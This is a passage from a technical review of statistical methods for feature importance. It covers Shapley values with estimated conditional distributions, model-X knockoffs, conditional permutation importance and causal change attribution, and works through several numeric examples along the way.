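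In Gnasso's formula, the orders have no row index, which suggests that all the rows in a fold share the same 30. If so, the estimate rests on 90 random orders however many rows there are, and their luck adds a standard deviation of

$$\frac{(8.41-0.76)/2}{\sqrt{90}}\approx0.40.$$

Together with the reported standard errors, this gives a predicted total spread of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43 for the three sample sizes, and predicted coverage of 0.75, 0.63 and 0.51. These figures are close to those in the table.

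The reported standard error doesn't include this noise because it measures differences between rows, and every row in a fold uses the same orders. Gnasso varied the number of orders, but only with independent features, for which the order makes no difference. The paper also notes that the number of orders should be at least as large as the number of rows for this noise to be negligible, but the experiments used 30 orders.

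If shared orders are the cause, drawing new orders for each row would reduce the extra noise from 0.40 to about 0.03 at 500 rows. With five features, the analyst could also eliminate this noise by computing all 32 coalitions. Gnasso recommends reporting either one importance for the collinear group or a bootstrap standard error. The group importance would work under either explanation, but the standard error would work only if each repetition redrew the orders.

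### The wrong family of copulas

Gnasso also fitted a Gaussian copula to features that followed a Clayton copula, in which low values occur together more often than high values. Coverage was 0.80 for feature 1 and 0.88 for feature 2, and Gnasso attributes the shortfall to the wrong copula family. But the two features were about as dependent as Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.87, and at that level intervals from the correct family probably fail too. If the standard error was near 0.3, as in the near-collinear test, the bias of $-0.109$ for feature 1 alone would lower its coverage only to about 0.93.

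The same caution applies to Gnasso's analysis of 2,000 rows of the California Housing data. Median income was by far the most important feature, followed by latitude and longitude, whose scores were nearly equal and had standard errors of 4–6%. Latitude and longitude are strongly dependent on each other, so the true uncertainty in their scores could be considerably larger.

### Powers of SHAP values

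Many programs instead summarise importance by averaging the absolute or squared local scores over the population. These averages don't minimise anything, so a small error in the local scores has a first-order effect on them. If the analyst estimates a score of 1 as 0.9, its square falls from 1 to 0.81.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct corrected estimates of $\mathbb E|\phi(X)|^p$ under marginal removal, where $\phi(X)$ is one feature's local score. They explain the true average outcome $\mu(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, which the analyst must estimate. For $p\ge2$, their score uses two independent rows, $(X,Y)$ and $(X',Y')$:

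$$|\hat\phi(X)|^p+\hat\gamma(X)\bigl\{\psi(X,X';\hat\mu)-\hat\phi(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr\}.$$

Here $\psi$ is the Shapley value at $X$ when the values of all removed features come from a single row $X'$, and the average of $\psi$ over $X'$ is $\phi(X)$. The weight $\gamma$ is the derivative of $|\phi|^p$ with respect to $\phi$, which is $2\phi$ when $p=2$.

The term with $\hat\gamma$ corrects for the error in $\hat\phi$. In the example it adds $2\times0.9\times(1-0.9)=0.18$ to 0.81, which gives 0.99. This calculation assumes that $\psi$ averages 1, which requires the right $\mu$. If errors in $\hat\mu$ lower that average to 0.95, the term adds only 0.09 and the result is 0.90. The term with $\hat\alpha$ uses the errors of $\hat\mu$ on real outcomes to estimate the missing 0.09. An analyst explaining a fixed model does not need the $\hat\alpha$ term, because the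 model's predictions are known exactly.

The weight $\alpha$ brings the features' dependence back into the problem. Marginal removal evaluates $\mu$ at hybrid rows, but real outcomes exist only for real rows. The analyst therefore has to reweight the real rows to resemble the hybrids, using the ratio

$$\omega_S(x)=\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)}.$$

The theorem requires slightly more than a finite average of $\omega_S^2$ over real rows. Whitehouse and colleagues call this condition mild, but for two Gaussian features the condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5. Marginal removal doesn't require estimating the dependence between features when the model is known, but it does when the target is the unknown relationship between features and outcome.

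### The required rates

For $p\ge2$, the error in $\hat\phi$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Other conditions limit products of errors. For example, the error in $\hat\alpha$ times the error in $\hat\mu$ must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so an accurate $\hat\mu$ can make up for a poor $\hat\alpha$. If one error shrinks like $n^{-0.4}$ and the other like $n^{-0.15}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-0.55}$, which is enough. Chernozhukov and colleagues obtained a similar product for the effect of a treatment, and some tests for irrelevant features also rely on such a product. In addition, $\hat\mu$ must be accurate on hybrid rows, where data may be sparse.

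The mean absolute score ($p=1$) is the most common summary and the hardest to handle, because the slope of $|\phi|$ jumps at zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$. With $\beta=10$, a score of 0.5 hardly changes, but a score of 0.1 becomes 0.076. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but bends the curve more sharply near zero, which magnifies the second-order error.

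The analyst must therefore increase $\beta$ with the sample size at a rate that depends on how many people have scores close to zero. If the density of $|\phi|$ is bounded near zero, $\beta$ must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$, and the error in $\hat\phi$ must then shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$. A kernel method with the rate given earlier would achieve this only when there is a single feature.

### What the experiments tested

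Whitehouse and colleagues did not test the coverage of their intervals. They tested a related method that learns the whole function $\phi(x)$ using a training loss with added correction terms. They simulated five Gaussian features and a nonlinear outcome, and trained neural networks on 500 to 20,000 rows with six random seeds.

With the corrected loss and all the data used for both $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\phi$, the mean squared error fell from 0.681 at the smallest sample size to 0.141 at the largest. With the uncorrected loss and the data split between the two networks, it fell from 1.745 to 0.288. Because the two versions differ in both loss and data use, the gap between them overstates the effect of the correction alone. The researchers report that the correction consistently helped and that reusing the data helped most in small samples. They estimated the density ratios with a Gaussian model,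 which was the correct family here, so the experiment does not test the effect of a wrong model.

They leave conditional scores to future work, but the running example shows that a correction can work for those scores too. Feature 2's conditional local score is $0.8x_2$, with a mean square of 0.64, while the fitted correlation gives $0.6x_2$, with a mean square of 0.36. Adding the average of $0.6x_2\,(2x_1-1.2x_2)$, which is 0.24, raises the estimate to 0.60. With more features, the weight on each coalition's prediction error is itself a conditional mean, so the analyst would have to fit more regressions.

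### Errors that persist

All these guarantees require nuisance errors to shrink as the sample grows. If the sampler is misspecified, the second-order error remains. If the analyst in the running example keeps using a correlation of 0.6, the estimated importance of feature 2 converges to 1.20 instead of 1.28. A 95% interval that allows only for sampling noise would contain 1.28 about 87% of the time with 500 rows, but only about half the time with 3,000 rows.

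Squaring the error also helps only when the error is small compared with the quantity of interest. Suppose $X_2=X_1^2$, $f=x_2$, and a Gaussian sampler treats the features as unrelated. The correct importance is 1 for each feature. The sampler predicts the overall average for every value of $X_1$, so feature 1 appears not to reduce the loss and scores 0, while feature 2 scores 2. Apart from noise in the sampler's draws, feature 1's contribution is close to zero for every row, so its interval would be very narrow and would exclude the correct value of 1.

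These methods help less with single predictions than with averages. A local score depends on $v(S)$ at one input, and correcting that value requires real rows with the same known features. In the earlier gene-variant example, 1,000 patients would include about 10 carriers. Averaging the model's predictions for those 10 would change the carriers' $v(\{1\})$ from the sampler's 0.1 to about 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.1.

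Continuous features usually have no exact matches, so the analyst has to use nearby rows, which become scarcer with each additional known feature. Gnasso restricts the method to global importance partly for this reason, expecting that intervals for local scores would contain the true value too rarely. Whitehouse and colleagues also bound only the average squared error of their learned function $\hat\phi(x)$ over the population, and an average of 0.01 could include an error of 1 for one person in a hundred.

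## Significance tests with an estimated conditional distribution

Analysts who screen thousands of genes often need a yes-or-no answer, rather than a score, about whether feature $j$ carries any information about the outcome $Y$ once all the other features, $X_{-j}$, are known. A feature that carries none is called a null feature. Conditional Shapley values don't answer this question. Suppose $Y$ is $2X_1$ plus noise and feature 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1. Feature 2 is null, but its Shapley importance is 1.28 because it helps predict $Y$ when feature 1 is missing.

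Many tests compare the feature with a fake copy drawn, without using $Y$, from the feature's estimated conditional distribution given $X_{-j}$. If the feature is null and the distribution is right, the copy relates to $Y$ and the other features exactly as the original does, so neither should look more important. These tests require no assumption about how $Y$ depends on the features, but a wrong distribution can make a null feature look important. If the analyst estimates the correlation above as 0.6, the copy of feature 2 follows feature 1 less closely than the original does, so its correlation with $Y$ is weaker.

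### Knockoffs and the false discovery rate

Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, test all the features at once. They aim to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, to a target $\alpha$. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a copy, or knockoff, of every feature, such that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all $2d$ columns unchanged.
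2. Compute an importance for each feature and each knockoff, for example the absolute coefficients in a regression on all $2d$ columns.
3. Let $W_j$ be the feature's importance minus its knockoff's. For a null feature, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t>0$ for which
$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le\alpha,$$
and select the features with $W_j\ge t$.

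The numerator in the last step estimates the number of false discoveries, because null features should produce about as many large negative differences as large positive ones. Suppose ten features have differences of 6.1, 5.2, 4.4, 3.9, 3.1, 2.8, −2.0, 1.5, −0.9 and 0.4, and the target is 20%. At $t=2.8$ the ratio is 1/6, which is below the target. At $t=2.0$ it rises to 2/6, and it stays above 20% for every smaller threshold, so the method selects the first six features. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a method with a target of 10% selects either at least ten features or none.

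The swapping condition is stricter than drawing each copy separately, and when features are strongly dependent, it forces knockoffs to closely resemble their originals. For two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.9, if both knockoffs are equally correlated with their originals, that correlation must be at least 0.8. Features with real effects are then hard to distinguish from their knockoffs.

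### How a wrong distribution raises the false discovery rate

Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, ask what happens when the analyst builds the knockoffs from fitted conditional distributions $q$ instead of the true ones, $p$. They measure the error for feature $j$ by

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j=\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p(X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})\;q(\tilde X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})}{q(X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})\;p(\tilde X_{ij}\mid X_{i,-j})},$$

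where $X_{ij}$ is the feature's value in row $i$ and $\tilde X_{ij}$ is its knockoff's. The average of this quantity is the KL divergence between the data before and after swapping the feature with its knockoff. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the two columns are so hard to tell apart that a null feature's $W_j$ is at most about $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely to be positive as negative. This leads to the bound

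$$\mathrm{FDR}\le\min_{\varepsilon\ge0}\Bigl\{\alpha e^{\varepsilon}+P\bigl(\max_{j\text{ null}}\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j>\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

It holds for any outcome and any importance measure that treats features and knockoffs alike, provided the analyst fitted $q$ on separate data.

The bound is useful only if the fitted probabilities are very accurate, because the sum covers all $n$ rows. Suppose there are 1,000 rows and 100 independent binary features, each equal to 1 with probability 0.5, and the fitted probabilities are all 0.501. A lemma in the same paper then limits every $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ to 0.55 with 99% probability. For a target of 10%, the false discovery rate is at most $0.1e^{0.55}+0.01$, or about 18%. If the fitted probabilities are 0.51, the lemma's limit on $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is 6.2, and the bound on the false discovery rate exceeds 100%. Estimating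 a probability of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.001, the size of the error in the first example, takes 250,000 rows.

Barber and colleagues find a similar requirement for Gaussian features. If each column of the inverse covariance matrix has at most $k$ nonzero entries, the number of extra rows without outcomes must be much larger than $nk(\ln d)^2$. With 1,000 rows, 1,000 features and $k=5$, that expression is about 240,000. Geneticists may have this many genotypes, but few other researchers have that many extra rows.

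Barber and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j\ge\varepsilon$ with probability at least $c$, there is an outcome and a selection procedure whose false discovery rate is exactly $\alpha$ when $q$ is right, but at least

$$\alpha\,\bigl(1+c\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})\bigr)$$

when $p$ is the truth. With fitted probabilities of 0.51, $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ exceeds 0.65 about 39% of the time, so some procedure with a 10% target has a rate of at least 11.9%. No universal guarantee is therefore possible unless $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ is usually small. The two bounds nearly match for small errors, but the lower one never exceeds $2\alpha$, while the upper one grows without limit.

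The procedure in the lower bound is designed to exploit the sampler's error and is not the knockoff method, but a knockoff analysis could also exploit that error. With a fitted probability of 0.51, an importance measure that gives a higher score to the column with fewer 1s would score the real feature above its knockoff in 67% of samples. An ordinary measure, such as the correlation with the outcome, would do so in about half of samples. Barber and colleagues therefore expect the actual inflation to be smaller than their upper bound.

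### A weaker notion of closeness

*ARK* (Fan, Gao and Lv, 2023) measures closeness by pairing the knockoffs that the analyst draws with perfect ones made from the same random numbers. The theory requires a small root-mean-square gap between each pair of columns, which the paper relates to a type of Wasserstein distance. The perfect knockoffs only have to exist, so the analyst need not construct them. In the binary example with a fitted probability of 0.51, the paired columns would differ in about 1% of rows whatever the sample size, whereas the average $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j$ grows with every additional row.

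The table compares what the two approaches require for the false discovery rate to be at or below the target in the limit of large samples. In the first case, the features follow a $t$ distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the analyst draws Gaussian knockoffs. In the second, the features are Gaussian and the analyst estimates their covariance. The outcome has $s$ nonzero regression coefficients, $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and "≫" means "grows faster than".

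| Features | Requirement from the KL bound | Requirement from pairing |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ treated as Gaussian | $\nu^2\gg n\min(n,d)$ | $\nu^2\gg s^4(\ln d)^{4+4/\gamma}$ |
| Gaussian, estimated covariance | $N\gg nk(\ln d)^2$ separate rows | $\sqrt n\gg sk(\ln d)^{3/2+1/\gamma}$, same rows |

For $t$-distributed features, the second approach requires degrees of freedom that grow with the number of real effects rather than the number of rows. It also lets the analyst estimate the covariance from the same rows used for the test. But these results assume a sparse linear model, an increasing number of strong effects, and a particular regression-based importance measure.

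The advantage in the first row concerns how the requirements grow, and it can take enormous samples to appear. With 300 rows, 400 features and 50 real effects, the KL requirement is $\nu\gg300$, while the other requirement is $\nu\gg3.2$ million even with $\gamma=1$, the most favourable limit. With only five real effects and as many features as rows, the other requirement becomes the smaller of the two at roughly 900,000 rows.

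Fan and colleagues simulated the smaller of these settings with a target of 20%, along with a logistic model with 30 real effects. Each figure is an average over 100 repetitions.

| Degrees of freedom | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate, linear model | 23.8% | 19.0% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| False discovery rate, logistic model | 17.5% | 16.2% | 18.6% | 16.9% |

The rate was close to or below the target even though the degrees of freedom were far below what either theory requires. In another simulation, with Gaussian features and a covariance estimated from 150 to 500 of the rows used in the test, the rate stayed between 14% and 21%. Both theories therefore look pessimistic for this importance measure.

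Fan and colleagues show that knockoffs must be much more accurate when features are scored by their plain correlations with the outcome than when they are scored by regression coefficients. In the example with $Y=2X_1$ plus noise, a knockoff of feature 2 with the wrong dependence on feature 1 has the wrong correlation with $Y$. In a regression that includes feature 1, both feature 2 and its knockoff have true coefficients of zero, so the mistake does little harm, and an accurate model of the outcome can compensate for an inaccurate knockoff sampler.

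### Conditional permutation importance

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) studies this kind of protection for conditional permutation importance (CPI). The analyst fits a model $\hat\mu$ to the outcome and a second, usually simpler, model $\hat\nu$ that predicts feature $j$ from the other features. On test rows, the analyst shuffles the residuals $X_j-\hat\nu(X_{-j})$ between rows and adds them back to the predictions $\hat\nu(X_{-j})$. CPI is the increase in $\hat\mu$'s average loss when these values replace the real values of feature $j$.

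Shuffling gives correct draws in large samples if $\hat\nu$ converges to the true conditional mean and the residual is independent of the other features, as it is for Gaussian data. The residual can be far from independent, for example when $X_2=X_1^2$. If $X_2=4$, then $X_1$ must be 2 or −2, but a regression of $X_1$ on $X_2$ predicts 0 for every row. The shuffled values of $X_1$ are therefore draws from its overall distribution, and nearly all of them are impossible given $X_2$. The results below still apply if another conditional sampler replaces this one.

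For a null feature, CPI converges to zero if either the sampler or the model is right in the limit, a property called double robustness. When the sampler is correct, the altered rows have the same joint distribution with $Y$ as the real ones, so the average loss doesn't change. If the model ignores the feature, its predictions don't change whatever the sampler draws. The guarantee also needs technical conditions, such as a bounded, continuous loss in the case where the sampler is correct.

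Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) instead refits the model without feature $j$ and measures the increase in loss. Under squared error and independent noise, the expected scores of a null feature are

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{CPI}]=\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat\mu(\tilde X)-\hat\mu(\tilde X'))^2\bigr]+2\,\mathbb E\bigl[(\mu(\tilde X)-\hat\mu(\tilde X))(\hat\mu(\tilde X)-\hat\mu(\tilde X'))\bigr],$$

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{LOCO}]=\mathbb E\bigl[(\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})-\hat\mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[(\mu(X)-\hat\mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

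Here $\mu$ is the true average outcome given all the features, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the true average given all but feature $j$. The row $\tilde X$ contains a draw from the true conditional distribution, and $\tilde X'$ contains one from the fitted distribution. Both terms for CPI include the difference $\hat\mu(\tilde X)-\hat\mu(\tilde X')$, which is zero if the model ignores the feature or the two draws are equal. LOCO subtracts the errors of two separately fitted models, and these errors need not be equal.

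Suppose $Y=2X_1$ plus noise, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, and the fitted model is $2x_1+0.1x_2$. If the sampler uses a correlation of 0.6, feature 2 has an expected CPI of −0.0024. Correcting either the model or the sampler makes it exactly zero. LOCO gives −0.01 even if the smaller model, fitted without feature 2, is perfect.

### Quadratic and linear decay

When both the model and the sampler improve with more data, their errors multiply. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that for linear regression with Gaussian features, a null feature's expected CPI shrinks like $1/n^2$, while LOCO's shrinks like $1/n$. Ordinary least squares allows an exact comparison. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the analyst fits the model and the sampler on separate samples of $n$ rows, the expected values are

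$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{CPI}]=\frac{\sigma^2(d-1)}{(n-d)(n-d-1)},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{LOCO}]=-\frac{\sigma^2(n-1)}{(n-d)(n-d-1)}.$$

Halving CPI puts the two methods on the same scale, because CPI gives a real effect twice the value that LOCO does in large samples. With 20 features and $\sigma=1$, the results are:

| Training rows | Half of CPI | LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.022 | −0.056 |
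| 200 | 0.0006 | −0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | −0.0010 |

CPI's bias is smaller than LOCO's by a factor of $(n-1)/(d-1)$, so its advantage is large only when there are many more rows than features. LOCO's bias is also negative here, which makes null features look slightly harmful, so by itself it would not cause false discoveries. The random variation in LOCO's scores is a more serious problem for a test.

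### Turning the score into a test

As a model's dependence on a null feature shrinks, the change in loss goes to zero in every row, and so does the reported standard error. The normal approximation to the score's distribution then fails, so Gnasso's theorem excludes null features. Some researchers add a margin proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ to the interval. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the faster decay of CPI to justify a margin proportional to $1/n$ in the linear case.

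They also propose using a Wilcoxon or sign test on each test row's loss before and after the replacement to check whether increases outweigh decreases. With a perfect sampler, the false-positive rate is at most the chosen significance level. Using a fitted sampler raises this bound by the total variation distance between the fitted and true conditional distributions.

Their proof measures this distance over all the test rows together, so the distance grows with the size of the test set. Suppose the fitted distribution is Gaussian with the right spread, but its mean is too high by the same small amount in every row. If this gives a total variation distance of 0.01 per row, the distance over 200 test rows is 0.14, and the bound on the false positive rate of a 5% test is 5% + 14% = 19%. The bound does not include the protection from the model, so the actual rate may be much lower.

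### Simulations and real data

Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated 50 correlated Gaussian features. The outcome depended on products of four of them, and a fifth feature determined which product counted. They fitted $\hat\mu$ with a combination of random forests, boosted trees and other methods, but $\hat\nu$ with only a sparse linear regression. The scores of null features varied less under CPI than under LOCO. CPI was also faster, because it did not refit the complex model for each feature.

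In a linear simulation with 100 features, a quarter of them important, CPI with a margin of order $1/n$ detected the most real effects and kept false positives at the 5% target. A version of LOCO that uses separate data for its two losses exceeded the target unless the sample was large. When the outcome was a polynomial of degree three, CPI with the $1/n$ margin and a bootstrapped standard error no longer controlled false positives. With the $1/\sqrt n$ margin, CPI produced no false positives, which suggests that this margin was too conservative.

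The experiments on real data added an artificial null feature to each of five public data sets, which ranged in size from 442 diabetes patients to 20,640 California districts. This feature was made from the real features plus independent noise, with varying levels of correlation with them. CPI gave it almost no importance at any level. On the breast cancer data, with 569 patients and 30 features, the Wilcoxon test selected real features while controlling false positives on the artificial one, whereas the tests with a $1/n$ margin selected no features.

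This experiment favours the method in two ways. The artificial feature is a function of the others plus independent noise, which is the form that shuffling residuals requires. Also, nobody knows which original features are null, so selecting more features does not prove that a test is better at finding real effects.

### When the model uses a null feature

The half of the guarantee that covers a bad sampler assumes that the fitted model stops using null features as the sample grows. This is plausible for many methods. For example, a null feature's coefficient in a correctly specified linear regression converges to zero. But a model trained on limited data may still use a null feature that closely resembles an important one.

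Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated $Y=X_1^2$ plus noise with a null feature $X_2$, and measured how much the loss increased when they shuffled $X_2$ without regard to $X_1$. With 800 training rows, most models hardly used $X_2$. When the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ was 0.9, support vector regression and nearest-neighbour prediction used $X_2$ slightly. At a correlation of 0.6, every model relied on it less as the sample grew. On real data sets, neural networks used an artificial null feature when it was highly correlated with the other features. They therefore recommend conditional samplers over simple shuffling, even when the model seems not to use the feature.

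Correlation is most harmful when the sampler has a persistent error. Suppose a least-squares model is fit to 100 rows of $Y=2X_1$ plus noise with variance 1, and the sampler's slope for predicting $X_2$ from $X_1$ is always 0.2 too low. Half of feature 2's CPI then averages 0.001 when the correlation between the features is 0.8, and 0.021 when it is 0.99. The higher correlation makes the model's coefficient for feature 2 much less certain, so the squared coefficient is 18 times as large on average.

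### Why real effects are different

Double robustness applies only to null features. A good model has to use a feature with a real effect, so its predictions change with the sampler's draws, and a better model cannot make up for the sampler's error. In the example with $Y=2X_1$ plus noise and a correlation of 0.8, the best predictor's loss rises by 1.44 without feature 1. With a perfect model and a sampler that uses a correlation of 0.6, half of CPI is 1.60 instead of 1.44, and more outcome data would not remove this error.

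An error in the model also biases the importance estimate, even with a perfect sampler. If the fitted model is $1.9x_1$, its coefficient is 5% too low, and half of CPI is 1.37, which is also 5% too low. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reduce this error with Sobol-CPI, which averages the model's predictions over $K$ draws before computing the loss, then multiplies the result by $K/(K+1)$ to remove the finite-draw bias described earlier. With many draws, the estimate in this example is 1.436. The theory for large $K$ requires both $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so an accurate estimate of one no longer compensates for a poor estimate of the other.

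Averaging also weakens the protection for null features. With the model $2x_1+0.1x_2$ and a perfect sampler, a single draw gives feature 2 an expected score of zero, but averaging many draws gives it −0.0036 because it removes the noise that $x_2$ adds to the predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which one draw is better for deciding whether a feature matters and many are better for measuring how much.

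## Attributing a change to the mechanisms of a causal model

Shapley scores can also explain why an outcome changed between two periods or two groups. Suppose a shop's purchase rate falls, and its owner wants to know whether different people are visiting or the same kinds of people are buying less. The Shapley calculation then divides the change among conditional distributions instead of features, so an error in an estimated distribution is an error in one of the things being scored.

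### Swapping old mechanisms for new ones

A causal model includes a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the graph to write the joint distribution as a product,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{j=1}^m P(x_j\mid pa_j),$$

where $pa_j$ are the direct causes of $x_j$. Each factor is called a mechanism, and they assume that one mechanism can change without altering the others. For a set $T$ of mechanisms, take the new versions of those in $T$ and the old versions of the rest. The average outcome under this mixed distribution is $v(T)$, and the Shapley formula divides the total change among the mechanisms.

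In the shop, there are two mechanisms: the mix of first-time and returning visitors, and the purchase rate of each group.

| Mechanisms replaced | Returning visitors | Purchase rate, first-time | Purchase rate, returning | Overall purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Visitor mix | 60% | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Purchase behaviour | 40% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Both | 60% | 10% | 20% | 16% |

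The visitor mix contributes $\frac12(22-18)+\frac12(16-14)=3$ percentage points, and purchase behaviour contributes $\frac12(14-18)+\frac12(16-22)=-5$. These add up to the fall of 2 points. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same method to a change in a predictive model's performance.

Replacing the mechanisms in causal order instead gives scores of 4 and −6 here. Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, prefer a fixed order when the graph allows only one, because they consider the other orders impossible. But mechanisms don't have to change in the causal order of their variables. Visitors' buying habits could easily have changed before the mix did. The two sets of scores measure different things, and neither contains an estimation error.

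### How an error in one mechanism spreads

The shop can measure the first and last rows of the table directly. Nobody has observed the two middle rows, so the analyst must build them from estimated mechanisms.

Suppose the analyst estimates the old purchase rate of returning visitors at 25% instead of 30% but gets everything else right. The second row falls from 22% to 19%. If the analyst uses the measured averages for the first and last rows, the visitor mix scores 1.5 instead of 3, and purchase behaviour scores −3.5 instead of −5. The error halves the visitor mix's score even though the analyst estimated the mix correctly.

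Using the fitted model for all four rows gives scores of 2.5 and −2.5. These sum to zero, but the purchase rate fell by 2 points, so we can at least tell that something is wrong.

With $m$ mechanisms there are $2^m$ mixed distributions, and each estimated mechanism appears in half of them. Applying the range bound for conditional samplers to one mechanism at a time shows that the error in any mixed average is at most the outcome's range times the sum of the mechanisms' largest total variation errors. In the shop example, this bound is 5 points and the actual error is 3.

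An error in one mechanism spreads to the scores of others when the scores explain a change in the outcome. Budhathoki and colleagues also measure how much each mechanism itself changed, using the KL divergence between its old and new versions, averaged over the new distribution of its causes. By the chain rule, these divergences sum to the divergence between the old and new joint distributions. If the analyst averages over real rows of data, an error in one mechanism affects only its own score. But a mechanism can change a lot, and so get a high score, while hardly affecting the outcome.

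Sampling noise causes errors even in the scores of mechanisms that did not change, because the estimates from the two samples will differ. With 1,000 visitors per period and no change in the shop's purchase behaviour, the score for purchase behaviour would still have a standard error of about 1.7 points. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest testing whether the variable is independent of the period once its causes are known. If it appears independent, the analyst can pool the two samples to estimate the mechanism and set its score to zero. But with little data, the test can easily miss a real change, and a score of zero would then be wrong.

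In their simulations, several independent inputs added up to the outcome, and some of the means shifted. Linear regression, which had the correct form, recovered the scores accurately for every size of shift. The error from boosted trees grew with the size of the shift. More data reduced this error, but the trees never matched the linear model. Zhou and colleagues found that comparisons between months, with about 30 daily observations each, were often unstable even when the graph was right, so they limited their real applications to yearly comparisons.

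### Combining regression and reweighting

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) reduces these errors by estimating each mixed average in two ways. To find the purchase rate with the new mix and the old behaviour, the first method fits the old purchase rates by regression and averages them over the new visitors. The second averages the old purchases directly, weighting each old visitor by $\alpha(X)$, the ratio of the new to the old probability of that kind of visitor. Returning visitors get a weight of $0.6/0.4=1.5$ and first-time visitors get $0.4/0.6\approx0.67$.

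The combined estimate is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[g(X)]+\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[a(X)\,(Y-g(X))\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the fitted regression and $a$ is the estimated weight. The second term is a correction of the orthogonal kind described earlier. With the wrong rate of 25%, the first term is 19%. The correction is $0.4\times1.5\times(30-25)=3$ points, which restores the correct 22%. If the regression is right instead, the correction averages to zero whatever the weights are.

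When both are wrong, the errors multiply. If $\gamma$ is the true regression, the remaining error is

$$\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[(a(X)-\alpha(X))(\gamma(X)-g(X))\bigr].$$

With a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5 for returning visitors, the estimate is 21.4%, an error of 0.6 points, compared with 3 points for regression alone.

With more mechanisms, the method uses a chain of regressions. Suppose $X_1$ causes $X_2$, both cause $Y$, and only the mechanism of $X_2$ is new. The analyst regresses $Y$ on both variables in the old sample, regresses the fitted values on $X_1$ in the new sample, and averages the second regression's predictions over the old sample's values of $X_1$. Each regression has its own correction and weight. The estimate is right if either the regression or the weight is right at every step, and which one is right can differ between steps, a property called multiple robustness.

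The weights don't require density estimates. A classifier can be trained to predict which sample a row came from, and its predicted odds, adjusted for the sample sizes, give the density ratio. The method does need overlap, meaning that both samples could contain the same kinds of rows. For example, if a shop has just started selling abroad, its old data contain no foreign visitors, so reweighting those data can't give an old purchase rate for them.

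Quintas-Martinez and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, and their confidence intervals require the usual $n^{-1/2}$ condition on the product of the two errors. The same guarantees hold for Shapley scores, but with $K$ explanatory variables these scores require $2^{K+1}$ averages, each with up to $2K$ fitted functions, which takes much more computation than following one causal order.

Their main simulation had three mechanisms and 1,000 rows per sample. The misspecified models left out squared terms. The table gives the mean absolute error of the Shapley scores over 1,000 repetitions, averaged over the three mechanisms.

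| Fitted models | Regression only | Reweighting only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Weights misspecified | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| Regression misspecified | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Both misspecified | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| Neural networks | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
| Boosted trees | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.050 |

An error of about 0.05 remains even when both models are correct, so most of it is sampling noise. The combined estimator's error stays near this level unless both models are misspecified, in which case it can do worse than one of its parts. For one mixed average, its error was 0.113, compared with 0.059 for reweighting alone. The neural network results are more encouraging, because neither network was accurate enough alone but their combination was. In chains of 10 to 100 variables, the combined estimator also had the lowest maximum error,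 though its advantage shrank as the chains got longer.

### Attributing a change in an alarm score

A factory alarm leaves little time to collect data on the new state of the system. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, estimate Shapley scores in this situation. They divide each mechanism into two separate players, a function that describes how a variable responds to its causes and a noise distribution that describes everything else that affects it.

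Separating a mechanism's function from its noise can change which repair looks best. If the change in a sensor's function lowers the alarm score by 1.5 and the change in its noise raises it by 2, the sensor's combined effect is only about 0.5. Another component that raises the score by 0.8 would rank higher, although restoring the sensor's noise would lower the score more.

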